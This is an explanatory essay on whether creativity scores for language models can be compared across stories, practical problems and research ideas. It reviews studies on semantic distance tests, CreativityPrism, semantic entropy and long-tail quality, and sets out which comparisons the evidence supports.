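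Researchers check for invariance in steps, and each step permits a stronger comparison. Thermometers make the steps easier to see:

1. Both instruments must respond to the same property. A thermometer and a barometer fail at once.
2. Their units must match. A rise of 10 degrees means the same on the Celsius and Kelvin scales, so changes are comparable.
3. Their zeros must match. A reading of 20 is a mild day in Celsius and close to absolute zero in Kelvin, so levels are not comparable without a conversion.

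The usual check requires several measures of the property in each group. Researchers fit a statistical model in which one hidden quantity drives all the measures, then force its links to the measures to be equal in both groups and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

Comparing tasks is harder than comparing groups because the questions change too, but the same steps apply. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.8 points on stories and 0.4 points on research ideas. If raters use the whole scale for stories but score most ideas near the middle, the 0.4-point gap could reflect the larger advantage. Nobody has a formula for converting story scores into research-idea scores.

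### A creativity test that a simple program can win

Even a single test with the same wording for everyone can fail the first step. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave 55 models the Divergent Association Task, which scores a list of nouns by how far apart their embeddings are.

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short program to take the same test. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to the words already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people. The human score uses one set of word embeddings, GloVe, while the other two are averaged over three sets. The published scores for the models average about 84.5 on GloVe alone, so the models' lead over people is probably larger than it looks.

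A program can score 94 by looking up distances in the same table used for scoring, but nobody would call it creative. A person with the same score has presumably searched a lifetime of associations, so equal scores don't indicate equal amounts of one property. A model might get a high score in either of these ways, or by reciting a memorised list.

The evidence that the task measures creativity in people is also modest. Schapiro and colleagues note that its scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternative Uses Task, which correlates at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's reports of their own creative achievements.

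### What remains after general ability

Schapiro and colleagues compared such tests with seven benchmarks to find out what the tests predict in models. Three of the benchmarks cover creative writing, two cover the variety of repeated answers, one covers scientific ideas, and one, Kombine, covers combining unrelated concepts. For each pairing of test and benchmark, they calculated validity, which is the ordinary correlation between the two, and specificity, which is the correlation between the test and the part of the benchmark score that general ability doesn't predict. They used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as a proxy for general ability.

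An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Divergent Association: validity | Divergent Association: specificity | Remote Associates: validity | Remote Associates: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | 0.87 | 0.49* | 0.39* | 0.62* | 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | 0.77 | 0.76* | 0.53* | 0.44* | 0.08 |
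| Mazur's story benchmark | 0.47 | 0.61* | 0.68* | 0.51* | 0.28 |
| Variety, *Artificial Hivemind* | −0.59 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench utility | −0.32 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Kombine | 0.61 | 0.69* | 0.32 | 0.58* | 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that links three others, predicts creative writing well only when general ability is not controlled for. The Divergent Association Task remains linked to all three writing benchmarks after that control. None of the tests Schapiro and colleagues tried kept a significant specificity on more than one of the four kinds of creativity.

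The small samples weaken that last result. The specificity of 0.32 on Kombine comes from 18 models and has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which contains all three writing figures. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that, with 20 to 22 models on scientific ideas, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more. The safe reading is that nobody has yet shown any of these tests to be general.

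The column for MMLU-Pro matters more for comparing tasks. A correlation of 0.87 means that general ability accounts for about 76% of the variation in Arena's creative-writing scores. Schapiro and colleagues prove that this limits every possible test. If v is a test's validity and R is the benchmark's correlation with general ability, then

specificity ≤ v × √(1 − R²) + |R| × √(1 − v²)

A test that predicted Arena scores perfectly (v = 1) could have a specificity of at most √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49. Stronger models also do better on creative writing but give less varied answers, so rankings by writing and by variety will tend to conflict even if creativity affects neither.

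The top scorers on the Divergent Association Task show the same split. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first of the 55 models, but it put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists and used only 98 different words out of a possible 400. Cohere's Command R+, which ranked 14th, used 351. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity", meaning that a model can give a highly unusual answer but repeat it every time, as one model did when it kept suggesting pigment as a use for a brick.

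The paper traces part of the problem to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In five models tested before and after tuning, the average number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97, and it fell in every model. Llama 3.2 3B went from 341 different words to 13 and, after tuning, put "basket" in every list, yet its score rose from 82.0 to 84.0. The average score of the five models rose from 77.4 to 81.4, though one model accounts for more than half of the increase.

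### How far rankings agree

Hou and colleagues built CreativityPrism to compare models across domains. Its eight tasks cover creative writing, divergent thinking and logical reasoning (mathematics and programming), but not research ideas. Its 17 metrics measure quality, novelty or diversity. Across 17 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, the average correlation between two metrics' scores was 0.49 when they came from the same domain and 0.34 when they came from different domains. The difference is real but not large (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25).

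Part of the same-domain correlation may come from shared judges and shared answers. Three of the same-domain pairs compare scores that AI judges gave to the same answers on a single test, and these pairs correlate at 0.84 or more. Without them, the same-domain average would be 0.47 at most.

The table compares whole rankings using rank correlations calculated from the published scores, first for all 17 models and then for only the ten smaller open models (at most 72 billion parameters).

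| Rankings compared | All 17 models | Ten smaller open models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and divergent thinking | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Writing and logical reasoning | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| Divergent thinking and logical reasoning | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Quality and novelty | 0.77 | −0.04 |
| Quality and diversity | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Novelty and diversity | 0.70 | −0.24 |

The rankings agree fairly well across domains when all the models are included, but the agreement disappears among the ten smaller models. With ten models, chance alone often produces values as far from zero as 0.6, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. Still, they suggest that much of the agreement in the full set comes from the gap between larger and smaller models. The seven larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, beat the smaller ones on average in every domain, by 0.24 points out of 1 on logical reasoning, 0.18 on writing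 and 0.07 on divergent thinking. An evaluator choosing between two models of similar strength can learn little about their order in one domain from their order in another.

Novelty was the least consistent of the three dimensions. Models that scored well on a formula for surprise in short stories tended to do slightly worse on a measure of unfamiliar programming techniques (correlation −0.25). Hou and colleagues point out that each novelty metric uses a different reference. They also found that the programming metric is flawed because it doesn't require the program to work, so a nonsensical program with no recognisable technique gets a perfect novelty score.

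### One measure on all three tasks

Asking the same question in every task removes one source of disagreement, and Sen and colleagues came close to doing this. They applied semantic entropy, which measures how many different next steps a model considers, to 300 problems in each of three tasks. The practical problems came from the MacGyver dataset. The research task gave models an accepted idea and a new one and asked them to reason from the first to the second. The story task gave them an opening and an ending to connect.

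| Model | Practical problems | Research ideas | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.08 (0.63) | 2.07 (0.35) | 2.17 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 (0.27) | 2.04 (0.29) | 1.89 (0.03) |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 2.02 (0.52) | 1.72 (0.47) | 2.19 (0.48) |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 2.08 (0.44) | 1.66 (0.51) | 2.19 (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are task-success scores, out of 1, from a team of AI judges.

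Llama's range of steps is slightly broader than GPT-4o's on practical problems and much narrower on stories. Qwen3 with reasoning is last of the four models on practical problems and joint first on stories. A test of practical problems alone would have ranked Llama as the most inventive of the four, even though it would be the worst choice for fiction.

Sen and colleagues don't report margins of error for these figures. Llama's lead of 0.05 on practical problems could be noise, but its deficit of 0.28 on stories is less likely to be. The story scores are equivalent to about 6.6 equally likely ideas per step for Llama and 8.8 for GPT-4o.

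The entropy scores are better for comparing models on the same task than for comparing one model's scores across tasks. The model that groups the steps by meaning may split scientific claims more or less finely than story events, so using the same formula on every task does not establish measurement invariance.

The criteria for the success scores explicitly differ by task. The judges assess practical plans for feasibility, safety and effectiveness; research ideas for feasibility, relevance and scientific accuracy; and stories for coherence, realism and completing the plot. A story in which a neighbour turns into a heron would lose marks for realism, even if earlier scenes had prepared for it well. GPT-4o ranks first on practical problems and third on the other two tasks, which may be partly because the criteria differ.

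### One shared target

Wang and colleagues argue that creativity benchmarks, despite their differences, all target good performance in the "long tail", where the prompts, the answers or both are rare in a reference body of text. To test this, benchmark designers pick unusual prompts (such as contest problems that need a trick), tell the model to be creative, or add constraints that rule out the usual answer, as NeoCoder does.

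The proposal turns into a formula by giving each prompt a novelty score S between 0 and 1 and each model's answer a quality score q:

creativity = the average of S × q over all prompts

A quality lead of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score for a prompt with a novelty of 0.9 but only 0.03 for one with a novelty of 0.3. As an approximation that takes less work, Wang and colleagues average the quality of a model's answers on the most novel prompts in an existing benchmark, for example the top quarter. If they are right, the same method would work for stories, problems and research ideas, and only the reference and the quality measure would change.

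The researchers tested the idea on 15 benchmarks and 26 open models, measuring novelty by how rare the wording was. Creativity benchmarks did have rarer wording than ordinary benchmarks of the same type. The researchers then split a creative-writing benchmark into five equal groups of prompts, from least to most novel, and ranked the models within each. Agreement with Arena's creative-writing ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 in the three least novel groups and 0.39 and 0.33 in the two most novel. Graduate-level science questions showed a similar pattern, with values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.22. Performance on unusually worded science questions was therefore a better predictor of which models' writing people preferred than performance on ordinary ones.

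The proposal remains open to several objections. The writing figures are consistent with a comparison of 12 models, and with so few models, tau must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. The rising trend was significant on both benchmarks when the researchers used ten finer groups, but the link between novelty and agreement was weak (0.26) across eight whole writing benchmarks.

The choice of human reference is a more serious problem. Arena's creative-writing ranking correlates at 0.94 with its overall ranking, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as identifying the strongest models. Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot separate creativity from general ability. They add that creativity requires quality, which depends partly on ability, so subtracting ability would also subtract part of creativity. This is a fair criticism of how Schapiro and colleagues calculate specificity,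 but a buyer who already has a general ranking still learns little from a score that mostly reproduces it.

The formula also gives no credit for a model's own originality. The novelty score for a prompt averages over the answers of all the models, so every model gets the same S. In Wang and colleagues' tests, min-p sampling, a setting that stops a model from choosing very unlikely words, raised quality on the most novel prompts by 17.7% but lowered the overall novelty of the output by 16.3%. It therefore scored highest on the tail measure among the methods they tried for promoting creativity, even though the writing became more ordinary.

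### Separate abilities

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people for decades. John Baer has argued since the early 1990s that creativity is specific to domains and even to tasks. In his studies, the same pupils wrote poems and stories or made up mathematical problems, and experts rated the results. A pupil's rating on one kind of product hardly predicted the rating on another. Baer also criticizes general tests of creativity. Schapiro and colleagues cite a 2011 article of his that reports near-zero correlations between the Alternative Uses Task and creative achievement.

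Jonathan Plucker, who defended the idea of a general creative ability, replied that the result depends on the method. People who report many creative activities in one field tend to report many in others too, which suggests a general ability. Ratings of single products, however, are noisy, and this pulls correlations towards zero. Baer and James Kaufman later proposed a compromise in which some general requirements, such as intelligence and motivation, matter in every domain, and the rest depends on the domain.

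The results for models fit the compromise better than either extreme. Scores correlate across domains, but less than within them, and general ability could explain most of the correlation across domains. In people, general ability is less closely linked to scores on creativity tests. Schapiro and colleagues cite a correlation of at most 0.37 between intelligence and divergent thinking. The models in these comparisons range from a few billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, so differences in ability can outweigh everything else that affects their scores.

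Baer's position is also the safer assumption for evaluators. Wrongly treating the three tasks as separate leads only to some unnecessary testing, whereas wrongly assuming one general ability may lead someone to choose Llama 3.1 8B to write stories based on its scores on another task.

### Components in place of one score

An evaluator can also report novelty, value and set-level diversity for each task instead of "creativity". Hou and colleagues calculate an overall score but recommend that developers look only at the domain and dimension closest to their purpose. Sen and colleagues found that breadth of ideas correlated only weakly with task success, and that larger and newer models improved on success but not on breadth.

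Splitting creativity into components doesn't by itself make scores comparable across tasks. Novelty in a story and novelty in a program are as hard to compare as creativity was, and their correlation of −0.25 shows that the shared name doesn't guarantee they measure the same thing. Each component score still needs to be reported with its task and reference. Reporting three components on three tasks also takes nine numbers per model, and many readers will average them anyway.

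This is still the best of the three approaches for current systems. It doesn't require settling whether creativity is general, and if someone later shows that it is, the components can still be combined into one score. Wang and colleagues' tail measure can be one of the components, under a name such as "quality on unusual prompts".

### Which comparisons the evidence allows

| Claim | What it requires |
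|---|---|
| "A's stories are more original than B's" | The same prompts, raters and question, and a margin of error on the difference |
| "A beats B on all three tasks" | Three separate comparisons that each meet that standard; no common scale |
| "A's lead is larger on stories than on research ideas" | A common unit for the two tasks |
| "A is more creative than B overall" | Either a lead on every component of every task, or published weights and a check that other reasonable weights give the same order |
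| "A is more creative than its general ability would predict" | A few dozen models, to estimate what ability predicts |
| "Models are more creative than people" | Evidence that the test measures the same property in both |

Saying that one model ranks above another on all three tasks is safer than comparing their average scores, because rescaling a task's scores doesn't change the order of the models within it. The ranking still doesn't show that creativity explains the result, since a more capable model may rank higher on all three tasks through general ability alone. Comparing models with similar MMLU-Pro scores reduces that problem.

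The most practical way to compare scores across the three tasks is to measure models against people. Judges can compare each model's output with a human answer to the same prompt, and the evaluator can report how often the model wins. A model that wins 60% of the time on stories and 35% on research ideas is doing better on stories relative to those people. This result depends on who wrote the human answers. If hobby writers supplied the stories and professors supplied the research ideas, the 25-point gap may only mean that professors are harder to beat.
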